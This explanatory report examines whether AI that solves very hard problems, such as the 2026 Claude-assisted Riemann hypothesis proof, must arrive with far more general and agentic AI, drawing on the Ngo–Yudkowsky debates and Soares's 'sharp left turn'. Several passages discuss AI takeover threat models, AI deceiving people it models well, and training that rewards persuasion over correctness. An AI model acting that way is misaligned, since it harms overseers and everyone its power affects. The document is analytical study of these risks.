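# Whether AI That Solves Very Hard Problems Must Come With Far More General and Powerful AI

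## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

Some researchers hope to use artificial intelligence (AI) to solve problems that have defeated human experts, and to do so before anyone builds a far more general and powerful AI. Such a problem might be a conjecture in mathematics, an open question in biology, or AI alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Other researchers doubt that this order is possible. They think that whatever lets an AI solve such a problem also makes it good at most other things, gives it goals and keeps it growing more powerful, or that a system like that will appear in the same laboratory soon afterwards.

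A solver is an AI that can give decisive help with a named, very hard open problem. A successor is a much more general and powerful AI that comes from the same process as the solver, a small extension of that process, or the solver's own work. The dispute is over whether anyone can have a solver for a useful length of time without a successor.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test case. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from one family that is easy to locate. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. Mathematicians then spent 167 years trying to prove the conjecture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). Suppose a mathematician in 2025 wants an AI that can settle the hypothesis, but does not want there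 to be a superhuman AI that can do everything else as well. Could the first exist without the second?

The first half of her wish came true on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the wording of the hypothesis, which comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the hypothesis stated in Mathlib. Several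 separate checking programs accepted the exported proof, and two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. An error is therefore very unlikely, although mathematicians have yet to work out what the new ideas in the proof are.

Alpöge contributed to the work, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The definition of a solver therefore includes an AI that gives decisive help, even if it does not work alone.

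It is less clear whether the second half of the wish came true. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that it did, because superhuman research ability arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, an order he calls lucky. He wrote three days after the announcement, and part of his evidence is that no misbehaviour had been reported in the news. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* leaves the question open, since the proof might mean that superintelligence is close, or the ability behind it might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

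Plans to use AI for alignment depend almost entirely on whether it can help before generally intelligent machines arrive. The forum essay *A central AI alignment problem* argues that humanity probably has to master general intelligence before it spends much time working with such machines, because an accident within the first few years could kill everyone. Help from earlier AI could make that mastery possible. If only generally intelligent machines can help, people must trust one to show them how to make such machines trustworthy. Snider describes this as the standard objection to automating alignment research and takes the Riemann proof as evidence against it.

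### Capability, generality and agency

A phrase like "powerful AI" combines several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. Capability is how well a system does a given kind of task. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn to do, including tasks outside its training. Agency is choosing actions for their expected results and pursuing those results over time and despite obstacles.

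*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that urges governments to prevent the building of smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI, makes a similar division. It separates intelligence, generality and autonomy, and locates the danger where all three are high. Aguirre uses "autonomy" to mean acting with little outside input or oversight. This is not quite agency, since a thermostat can run for years without supervision but does not plan.

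A top chess program is extremely capable at one game but has almost no generality. Aguirre observes that it may make moves no human could predict, but it will only play chess. It has a limited kind of agency, since it compares moves by where they lead and keeps working towards a win while an opponent gets in the way. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, lacks even that. It takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks, returns a predicted shape, and does nothing more. By contrast, a chatbot such as ChatGPT in its plain question-and-answer form is very general but uneven in capability, and the user gives it a new goal for each task. The same underlying model can show much more agency once engineers connect it to tools and leave it running, so agency depends partly on how people set a system up.

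These cases show that the three properties can differ, but not that they can differ at every level of difficulty, which is the point in dispute. Coupling is the claim that two of them cannot in practice be raised separately, for example that capability at research cannot rise past some point unless generality or agency rises too. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes aiming for a system that is capable enough along the dimensions its designers want to use, and incapable enough along the others that it never gains the power of an unstoppable optimiser. This proposal depends on coupling being false, or at least loose.

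### How these systems are trained and run

Several of the arguments depend on where an AI's abilities come from and whether they can change while it works. Almost all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers run it on examples and measure the error in its output. They calculate whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then shift all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each step changes the weights w to w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. This method is called gradient descent, and training repeats the step a huge number of times. Engineers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, and they can train a network without understanding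 how it works.

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text. Aguirre explains that this produces broad abilities because the text contains the results of many different tasks, so a network that predicts it well must in effect learn to do them. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike pretraining, which rewards resemblance to what people wrote, reinforcement learning can reward any method that gets the result, including methods no person has used. This is why it is so prominent in arguments about agency.

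A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, even when the model works out something new. The context does change during use. This is the text the model takes in at each step, including its own earlier output, so a model can write down an intermediate result and build on it a thousand lines later. OpenAI's o1 and o3, now old, were early models trained to use such notes well. By Aguirre's figures, o1 scored 78% and o3 scored 88% on a test of doctoral-level science questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4o, which lacked that training, and about 70% for human experts.

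So a working AI can accumulate what it finds out in two places, its weights and its notes. Operators can erase the notes, or save them to files and supply them again the next day. They can also train the next version on the notes, which carries discoveries made during use into that version's weights.

Human evolution is the standard comparison here because it is the only process known to have produced minds that do research. Natural selection is a simple outer search in which genomes vary and the variants that leave more descendants become common. Neither number theory nor rocket engines plays any part in that process, yet it produced brains that learn, plan and search for answers within a single lifetime. Gradient descent is also a simple outer search, over a network's weights, and it too might produce networks that run their own searches.

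The comparison raises two worries. Selection for ordinary survival gave humans very wide abilities, so selecting an AI for success at one hard task may also produce abilities that extend well beyond it. And human science would continue even if genetic evolution stopped, because discovery now happens in people's minds and writings. Likewise, freezing the weights of a sufficiently capable AI might not stop its progress.

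The likeness has limits, however. Genomes carry very little knowledge, so every human has to learn about the world from infancy, whereas training stores an enormous amount of knowledge in a network's weights. Humans also have drives that evolved because our ancestors had to find food and compete with rivals. A network trained to predict text or prove theorems may lack those drives.

### Three readings of the claim

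The claim that AI able to solve very hard problems must come with far more general and powerful AI could mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

On the prerequisite reading, the solver must already be highly general and goal-directed, or it could not do the work. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* puts this bluntly: "Can't have a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer". It treats general intelligence as all-or-nothing, so that any system short of it will be useless for intellectual progress. In a milder version, the required generality would rise gradually with the difficulty of the problem. A single solver that clearly measures low on generality or agency would refute this reading for the problem it solved. Claude is not a clear example, because it is a general-purpose model. A defender can also say afterward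 that the problem was easier than it looked, which is a reason to name problems in advance, as people had done with the Riemann hypothesis. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove it.

The continuation reading is about what happens once the solver is running. An AI that reaches ideas new to everyone does so through some process of gaining understanding, and on this reading that process cannot be switched off while the AI keeps doing useful work. A solver that starts with modest abilities may therefore still grow into the successor. Researchers could check this by testing a solver on many unrelated tasks, letting it work for months until it has found something really new, and then testing it again. Unchanged scores would count against the reading. The solver would have to keep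 its notes for the second test, because a model with fixed weights and an empty context is the same model that took the first one.

On the by-product reading, the solver itself may be harmless, and the danger lies in the process that produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, came close to this position when the Riemann proof appeared. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the event to a company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a production line that could enrich it further. This reading would be refuted if the laboratory with the solver kept pushing the same methods hard for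 years and no successor came. If the laboratory deliberately held back, the lack of a successor would not be evidence either way.

### The interval between solver and successor

This report uses its own notation to state the disagreement more easily. A line of AI systems is a series in which each system is built from the last or by its methods. For a given line, T_h is when it first gives decisive help with a particular hard problem, and T_g is when it first yields a successor. The interval is T_g − T_h.

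The strong claim is that the interval is zero or negative. It is negative if the problem is so hard that only a successor, or a still later system, can help with it. The moderate claim is that the interval is positive but too short for people to check the solver's answer and act on it. How much time they need depends on the job. Those who deny both claims expect the interval to be long compared with the time needed.

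The prerequisite reading, at full strength, leads to the strong claim, and the by-product reading fits the moderate one. On the continuation reading, the interval depends on how much people use the solver. Every month of use brings T_g nearer, so an owner could lengthen the interval only by leaving the solver idle.

T_h differs between problems, and even between the two parts of a single problem. The Yang–Mills problem asks mathematicians to give a theory from particle physics a rigorous mathematical basis, and then to prove that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part on October 26, 2026, and a committee of five physicists convened by the company accepted it on November 10. The proof does not help with the mass gap, which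 the physicist Edward Witten guesses is "pretty far off". Such guesses can be too early or too late. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Suppose, for illustration, that the line of systems behind the Riemann proof yields a successor in January 2029. The interval for the Riemann hypothesis would then be a little over two years. If the same line first gave decisive help with alignment in November 2028, the interval for alignment would be only two months, and could not have been predicted from the interval for the Riemann hypothesis. A commenter under Snider's post makes much the same point, arguing that the proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but that if alignment is far harder, AI may become able to speed up its own development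 well before it can do anything lasting for safety.

T_g is also difficult to determine, because nobody has agreed on what would count as a successor. Another commenter asks Snider what he means by "broad real-world autonomy", and how research differs from it. Unless the answer is fixed beforehand, two observers can look at the same system and disagree about whether the successor has already arrived or is years away.

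## Whether hard problems and other tasks use the same thinking skills

The claim that general ability is a prerequisite for solving very hard problems assumes that different tasks use mostly the same thinking skills. If proving a theorem and outwitting a government do, an AI that becomes brilliant at theorems will also be close to brilliant at outwitting governments, even though nobody trained it for that. If each task needs its own skills, an AI could solve very hard problems and still be limited to a narrow range of tasks.

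Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky argued about this assumption in two long online conversations in September 2021. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated. The language model they had in mind was GPT-3, which is now very old. They started from Ngo's hope that AI will do most of the work of alignment once it is good enough. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one point from the transcript as his main argument, because what he says in a conversation depends on what the other person doubts, and here he was replying to Ngo.

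### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo suggested that an AI trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world far better than people do and still lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied by comparing this to engineers training an AI to drive red cars without ever showing it a blue one. Steering and braking don't depend on paint, so the AI will be able to drive blue cars too, whether or not the engineers want that. They can try to make it refuse, but just leaving blue cars out of the training won't make it unable to drive them while it stays very good with red ones.

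The AI might never drive a blue car, but Yudkowsky worried that it would still have the skill and could use it if anything inside the system ever directed it at one.

He also explained why training would tend to produce shared skills. A difficult problem breaks down into many smaller ones. Training could find a separate trick for each, but a few methods that fit together and work on all of them are easier to find, so most search procedures will find those first. Such methods are likely to work on other tasks too. For example, the skill of finding which of twenty assumptions led to a contradiction is useful in a proof, and it also helps a mechanic find out why an engine has stalled.

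The car comparison illustrates the claim but does not support it, because everyone agrees that a car's colour has nothing to do with driving it. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether mathematics and manipulating people use the same skills, like driving cars of different colours, or different skills, like driving and sewing.

Yudkowsky cited as evidence his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. Yudkowsky had pointed out that people can design cars even though the brain has no part for car design, as it does for vision. GPT-3 then turned out to be simpler in design than Yudkowsky had expected a general system to be, and to generalise more widely. Ngo accepted this as evidence against Hanson. But he thought GPT-3 also counted against Yudkowsky, because it could do a variety of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.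 Ngo said he would have been much less hopeful if language models had needed training on tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments before they could reason at all.

Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens by default, and he corrected Ngo whenever a paraphrase made it sound like a law of nature. He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, or an AI that drives only red cars. But he expected that the first good driver of red cars to come out of ordinary training would drive blue cars as well. To rebut him, a critic therefore has to show that the methods people actually use would produce a narrow solver first, not just that one could exist.

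### Deep and shallow patterns

If skills are so widely shared, it is puzzling that GPT-3 could write passable essays yet fail at so much else. Yudkowsky explained this by distinguishing two kinds of pattern that a network can learn. A deep pattern is a method of reasoning that works across many domains, while a shallow pattern is a memorised regularity that works only near the training data. He thought GPT-3 was an enormous collection of interacting shallow patterns, and therefore very unlike a human mind.

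Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a test for shallowness is whether a system fails on an example slightly outside its training data. If a model can answer "27 × 18" but can't find the area of a rectangle that measures 27 metres by 18, it has probably memorised something about multiplication without understanding what multiplication is for. Yudkowsky said he would have liked to predict this failure for GPT-4, which did not yet exist, but he admitted that OpenAI's code-writing model Codex had already shown the two abilities to be very close.

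Ngo wanted to use shallowness as a safety measure. Developers could train an AI to run scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days, but never train it to keep track of anything for longer. It might then reason very well for a day but lose track of what it was doing after a week, much as GPT-3 did after a few pages. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting memory was a sensible precaution, provided that developers raised the limit slowly and no further than the problem required, but he doubted that the limit would hold. As he remembered it, a model called Transformer-XL trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold extension, and Yudkowsky said that even a hundredfold extension wouldn't surprise him.

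A few weeks later, Ngo wrote up his position in a document that the others commented on. He argued that there is no sharp divide between memorising and reasoning, because a network that has to store more and more patterns must begin to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. For example, a table of answers works for multiplying small numbers, but a rule takes up far less space than a table with billions of entries. When the patterns come from the real world, the same pressure gradually produces a model of the world. Ngo thought the range of animal intelligence showed what such a gradual change looks like. He admitted that he had formed this view after seeing the GPT models, and that his earlier view was closer to Yudkowsky's.

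Yudkowsky called the mechanism correct but said it did not settle the matter. He argued that earlier kinds of network had also learned deeper patterns for a while and then got stuck, and that GPT-like networks might get stuck before reaching human depth. In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for a view close to that of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to improve without sudden jumps.

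If depth comes in degrees, developers could stop at a system deep enough to help with a particular problem but too shallow to be dangerous. If there is a threshold, systems below it may be useless for original science, while systems above it are already dangerous. The agreed test supports the view that depth comes in degrees, at least as a description of behaviour, because a model can succeed on problems slightly outside its training data and fail on those further from it. But the test can't rule out a sudden change in the mechanisms inside the network.

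### Opposite errors about what tasks share

Yudkowsky argued that a person who does not know which skills two tasks share will overestimate how easy it is to have one ability without the other, because each shared mechanism the person learns about makes the tasks seem more closely related. For example, people prove theorems with brains that evolved for making stone handaxes and dealing with other people. He told Ngo that someone who knew exactly how people reuse those abilities would find it more plausible that training an AI to prove theorems could also make it good at making handaxes and manipulating people.

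Ngo replied that people also err in the opposite direction, because they tend to lump human abilities together as one thing when they don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the parts of the brain that serve them, would be much more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

Earlier in the same conversation, Ngo had argued that evolution did a great deal to make human brains good at gaining power but very little to make them good at research. That history may be the only reason that humans who are good at research also want power. He argued that it should be much easier to build an AI as skilled at science as Einstein than one equally skilled at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but said Ngo would keep overestimating how much easier it was until he knew what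 the two skills had in common.

Neither argument shows how large the error is. Judging which error is larger would require knowing the mechanisms, and neither man could point to an agreed account of them. Yudkowsky said he had tried many times to explain what the tasks share and had failed, and that people might need to work through exercises to see it. In a comment on Ngo's document, he gave another reason for not spelling out what GPT-like systems lacked, which was that publishing a correct list would help others build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. This may be a good reason for silence, but outsiders then can't check that part of his case. They can only look at whether training an AI on one task improves it at others.

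### Theorems, science and alignment

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it did not. He imagined aliens offering humanity a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c when a + b = c. People could then try to build a shallow system that practises against itself until it has memorised a vast number of proof patterns. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but its huge memory and very deep search might be enough to find a proof, though he was not sure they would be.

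In formal mathematics, a computer can check every step. A system can easily try a million lines of attack and keep the ones that pass, so search can make up for weak insight. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero works in a similar way, with a network that proposes promising moves and a separate procedure that explores where they lead. A theorem prover would need some procedure of that kind to direct its search, since mathematicians prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. Yudkowsky thought this procedure could be powerful without being able to reason about itself.

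Ngo hoped for an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than people do but understands little else, except perhaps some other sciences. Yudkowsky's concession covered a shallow prover that does a lot of search, but he was more doubtful about a deep one. He thought an AGI as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

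Ngo wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at theorem proving and much else while still far from AGI, and that Yudkowsky seemed not to expect this. Yudkowsky objected in a comment on Ngo's document that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends, but "not so fine" with an AI designing tiny machines that factories made of proteins could build. The proof of November 2026 is therefore consistent with what both men said in 2021.

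#### Why science is harder to separate

Yudkowsky considered empirical science much more dangerous than theorem proving and asked Ngo to guess why. Together they arrived at three reasons.

One difference, which Ngo proposed, is that a machine can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. People may accept a persuasive mistake, so if their approval decides what training rewards, an AI can score well either by being right or by being persuasive.

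Science also requires hypotheses about the real world. A theorem prover can work without representing anything outside mathematics, but an AI that studies a disease needs some model of cells and drugs, and perhaps of the laboratory.

Finally, a scientist often has to design experiments. Suppose two hypotheses both explain why a drug works. A good experiment would turn out differently depending on which is true. To find such an experiment, an AI has to search possible actions for one with the right physical consequences. This is planning, a skill that is also useful far outside the laboratory.

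Ngo answered that contact with the real world comes in degrees. Some physics equations are hardly different from mathematics problems, while walking around in a body is at the other extreme. Data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is very unlike the sights and sounds one receives while controlling a body. He thought an AI could learn a lot of science from such data while having very little awareness of itself. Nearly every organism models itself, but only after strong evolutionary pressure to do so, and he doubted that an AI would do so by accident.

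Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought an AI that only studied data it had no hand in producing would be more dangerous than a theorem prover and perhaps less dangerous than an AI that runs experiments. But he thought the abilities an AI needs to influence the world at all matter more than how much influence a task requires. He said that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not be very different from making a million, because either would require most of modern biotechnology. Ngo replied that an AI can have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about its effects on the world, depending on its training data.

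Nearly all the cost of a vaccine comes with the first dose. Memory is different, because a system can have enough for a day's work but not for a month's. Reasoning about cause and effect could be like either, and the dialogue did not settle which.

Yudkowsky and Ngo had a similar disagreement about biology. AlphaFold 2 had recently succeeded without anything like human generality, and Yudkowsky said he could not have predicted that so little generality would be enough. Ngo asked what made designing nanomachines so different from predicting protein shapes. Yudkowsky replied that if both tasks took the same kind of thinking, a later AlphaFold might design nanomachines just as safely, but he thought they did not. He allowed that an AI might become good at nanoengineering by combining memorised patterns, without ever learning enough about people to be a threat. He called this one of the more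 plausible miracles one could name in advance, but he did not expect it.

#### Why alignment comes last

Ngo saw alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying it resembled one only in having some science in it. An AI that solved alignment for people would need to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. An AI that knows how to build minds may be able to build a more powerful one, and it can deceive people if it understands them well enough. Yudkowsky also called using an AI to solve alignment a chicken-and-egg problem, because the AI would already have to be safe.

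Yudkowsky judged all these problems by whether solving them could save humanity. He expected that three months to two years after a few groups had AGI, it would spread to others who would use it recklessly. He thought someone would have to use an early AGI to prevent this, which he called a pivotal act. When Ngo proposed ways of weakening an AI to make it safe, Yudkowsky asked what anyone would then do with it. He said he could easily build a very safe system, such as a rock, if it didn't have to be capable of saving the world.

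Yudkowsky's ranking is fairly encouraging for someone who only wants a proof or a new drug and doesn't need a pivotal act, since it puts formal mathematics as the easiest of these problems to solve with a limited AI. It also means that success in mathematics is weak evidence about alignment. But he gave the ranking in advance, so later events can count against it. If an AI gave decisive help with experimental science, designed the experiments itself and remained poor at dealing with people, it would be much harder to maintain that alignment research requires a dangerous system.

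### Handaxes and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky used human evolution as an example of abilities carrying over from one kind of task to another. Humans, whose brains were shaped by hunting, toolmaking and rivalry on the savannah, later learned mathematics and built nuclear power stations. Skill at mathematics might carry over to scheming in the same way. He told Ngo that intellectual problems are not special in this respect, and that an AI that learned to make handaxes in a sufficiently general way would also be close to being able to take over the world.

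He sketched how this might have happened. Early gains in intelligence may have come from something as simple as mates preferring neatly made handaxes. At some point it became very valuable to outwit other humans, which required modeling how they think. People could then use the same ability to think about their own thinking, and this made their intelligence much more general, although natural selection still favored only reproduction. For AI, this would mean that the same training on the same task could begin to produce quite different abilities after a certain point.

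Humans are poor evidence that mathematics requires general thinking skills. Natural selection never favoured mathematicians, so people must do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, whether or not mathematics requires them. The human case shows that one kind of mind can both prove theorems and understand people, but it can't show that a network trained on theorems from the start would need the same abilities.

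Ngo suggested estimating the danger of a particular AI by comparing how much different skills would improve its training score. For an AI being trained to design nanomachines, this means comparing the gain from modelling people with the gain from getting better at nanoengineering. If modelling people adds almost nothing, training will do little to encourage it. Yudkowsky objected that our ancestors gained nothing from being able to build nuclear power stations either, and that this ability came along with others that were useful to them. Ngo answered that this happened because genomes pass on so little knowledge that evolution favoured brains able to learn almost anything. He argued that neural networks do not face that limit, so the pressure on them towards general learning should be weaker.

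It is uncertain how severe that limit on genomes is. Most human DNA seems to do nothing useful, which suggests that there is plenty of spare room. But the real limit may be how much useful DNA selection can maintain, rather than space, because selection has to keep removing harmful mutations from useful DNA but not from useless DNA.

#### Ngo's explanation of the gap

Humans seem to have leapt far ahead of chimpanzees. If the leap came from a new way of thinking, an AI might suddenly acquire one too. Ngo thought it unlikely that the leap came from such a change, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two lines separated too recently for evolution to have made a major change in how brains reason. He pointed instead to three other differences. Humans have bigger brains, by a factor he remembered as three or four. They have many small adaptations that help them learn from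 others, such as babies' attention to language and habit of copying. They also grow up in a rich culture.

Ngo gave most of the credit to the small adaptations, because culture builds up only where people copy one another accurately. If a group invents nothing and passes on 90% of its techniques to each new generation, it has about 35% of them left after ten generations (0.9¹⁰). A group that passes on 99% still has about 90%. Slightly better copying can therefore allow a culture to build on what it learns instead of steadily losing it, even if nobody reasons any better.

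On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence but do not apply it to technology. AI systems learn from human writing from the beginning, so they have already received most of the benefit of culture. Ngo therefore did not expect them to make a second leap of the same kind.

Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussions, pointed out that AI could leap ahead for other reasons. If each step of reasoning has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps comes out right about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it comes out right about 90% of the time. A modest fall in the error rate could thus greatly improve an AI's programming, engineering and persuasion together. Shulman also thought that AI systems might develop forms of culture that are impossible for humans. His comment weakens the conclusion that AI has no leap to come, though it is compatible with Ngo's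 history of the human leap.

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggested that population size might explain part of the gap. Among a billion people who vary at random, the best will be far better than the average, and a few brilliant individuals can improve the culture for everyone. Ngo replied that members of a species interbreed, which limits how different they can be. Barnes was unconvinced because chance events during development could still make people differ greatly.

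#### The prediction about a question-answering AI

Ngo's explanation led him to expect that chimpanzees with human-like adaptations for learning from others, raised in a human culture, could do manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He found the results with Washoe, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family, moderately impressive but very uncertain. He also imagined a species with the general intelligence of chimpanzees that had evolved for abstract reasoning instead of physical survival, and claimed it would be better than humans at science. Nobody can test that claim, and Ngo called it a pretty weird thought experiment.

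Ngo's prediction about AI is easier to test. He expected that an AI trained only to answer questions, even if it became as good at this as a human, would still find it very hard to match people at practical tasks in the world without special training. He thought the difficulty would be closer to teaching science to chimpanzees than to teaching an adult human a new abstract subject.

Barnes doubted the comparison. In a comment on Ngo's document, she wrote that predicting the world and influencing it seem much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. This is a strong objection, because an AI that answers questions about how a negotiation will go has to know what different offers would lead to, and it can use the same knowledge to choose an offer. Yudkowsky went further and said that an AI that only writes plans becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to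 something that carries them out. Ngo's best defence is that acting well takes more than knowing what to do. It may also take persistence and a long memory, which question answering doesn't train.

### Whether abilities could spread suddenly

In notes on the disagreement, written after the second conversation, Soares said he did not expect systems made of shallow patterns to save or destroy the world. He expected a "phase shift" once AI could make deep plans whose parts all work towards one result. He admitted that GPT had surprised him and that he might be surprised again.

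In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that an AI will at some point begin to work well far outside its training, a change he called the "sharp left turn". He expected the AI to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without being trained for its most impressive feats. He did not think it would have to rewrite itself to do this, since humans have become far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

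Soares gave an explanation close to Yudkowsky's. He argued that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that these lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the same rules of arithmetic hold whatever a person is counting. He compared good reasoning to a well with sloping sides. A system approaching from any direction tends to slide in, becoming better at many things as it does. He saw nothing comparable that would pull the system's aims towards what people want, so he expected its good behaviour to break down while its abilities spread.

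As evidence, he pointed to records such as airspeed, altitude and the weight a creature can carry, which all rose sharply once humans appeared. He mentioned the reply that culture made the difference but chose not to argue the point, although Ngo had already developed a version of that reply in detail.

The flight records fit Ngo's explanation fairly well. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but nobody flew in a balloon until 1783. The sudden rise came long after brains changed, when people had accumulated enough knowledge about materials and gases. Soares could answer that 300,000 years is short in evolutionary terms, and that an AI might accumulate the knowledge it needs in weeks. That is possible, but it would be an argument about speed and no longer show that a new way of thinking brings all the abilities at once.

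Critics can also accept that two abilities have a common structure and still expect AI to gain one long before the other. Matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but the plentiful energy people have had since the industrial revolution has not led them to manufacture matter from it. By E = mc², a single kilogram takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 25 billion kilowatt-hours. Reasoning about science and pursuing goals in the world might be related in a similar way, with one of them much harder to reach than the other. Soares does not estimate the size of that difference in his essay.

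Another reply is that progress may come in small steps, so developers could test each version and correct what goes wrong before building the next. This would help a good deal, but only while people can still judge the AI's work and no competitor rushes ahead.

Soares's view is hard to test. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sudden change, but he could not name those levels in advance. He also conceded that, if he is right, people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, because most of the early evidence is already in. Steady progress from one model to the next is only weak evidence against him, because he never said when the sudden change would come.

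### What each view predicts

Ngo began his document by listing tasks that had required far less general AI than people expected: chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding. He predicted that this pattern would continue until AI was superhuman at theorem proving, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of scientific research. He expected useful help with alignment to come in the same period, before any AI was strongly superhuman at seeking power.

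Ngo thought most of the danger would come from open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for achieving long-term goals in a rich environment. He expected this kind of training to come late, because real-world feedback on long-term goals is slow and sufficiently rich artificial environments would be hard to build. He therefore expected training on limited tasks to change the world first. Yudkowsky did not think the difficulty of building environments would hold developers back for long, because setting a hard problem is usually easier than solving one.

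Yudkowsky expected an AI trained to a sufficiently superhuman level on a task to generalize from that task to taking over the world. This would probably happen more slowly if the task was theorem proving and a separate procedure did the searching. It would happen faster if the task was profitable or could save the world. He guessed that less than five years would pass between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that would destroy the world if someone ran it with more computing power. He also suspected that just making GPT-like networks larger would not lead to true AGI.

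For most problems, including alignment, Ngo expected a useful amount of time between the AI that could solve them and the far more powerful AI that would follow. Yudkowsky thought there might be such a gap for formal mathematics, but he expected hardly any for alignment. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it would be consistent with both views.

If an AI trained only on formal proofs turned out to be good at dealing with people, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. An AI that made major discoveries in experimental science but stayed poor at tasks outside its training would support Ngo's. Evidence from general-purpose models like Claude is harder to interpret because they were trained on text about persuasion and planning as well as mathematics, which may be why they are good at all three, if they are.

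## Whether AI skills rise together in tests and training experiments

When Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about shared skills, they had little evidence beyond analogies, GPT-3 and the history of the human brain. Researchers have since compared the test scores of thousands of AI models to see whether a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. They have also trained models in a single subject and tested them in others.

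### How researchers calculate a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He suggested that one general ability affected performance on all of them. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by checking whether models that score well on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions, also tend to score well on others.

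Suppose many models take tests in mathematics, coding and law, and the scores on each pair of tests correlate at 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A researcher rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. She then finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Because every pair of tests has the same correlation, the best weights are equal, and the variance of the combination is 1 + 2(0.7) = 2.4, or 80% of the total. The two remaining components have a variance of 0.3 each.

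Such percentages are easy to misread. With three completely unrelated tests, the first component would still account for a third of the variance, because the variance is split equally among three components. The share also depends on the number of tests. If three tests all correlate at 0.7, the first component has a variance of 1 + 2(0.7) = 2.4 out of 3, or 80%. With twelve tests that correlate equally strongly, it has a variance of 1 + 11(0.7) = 8.7 out of 12, or 72.5%.

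Some researchers prefer factor analysis, which separates the variance a test shares with the other tests from the variance specific to it. In the three-test example, a single factor explains all the correlations. It accounts for 100% of the shared variance but 70% of the total, because the other 30% of each test's variance is specific to that test. The same scores can yield 80%, 70% or 100%, depending on which figure the researcher reports. Studies of AI use all three, so a higher percentage in one study doesn't necessarily mean a stronger general factor.

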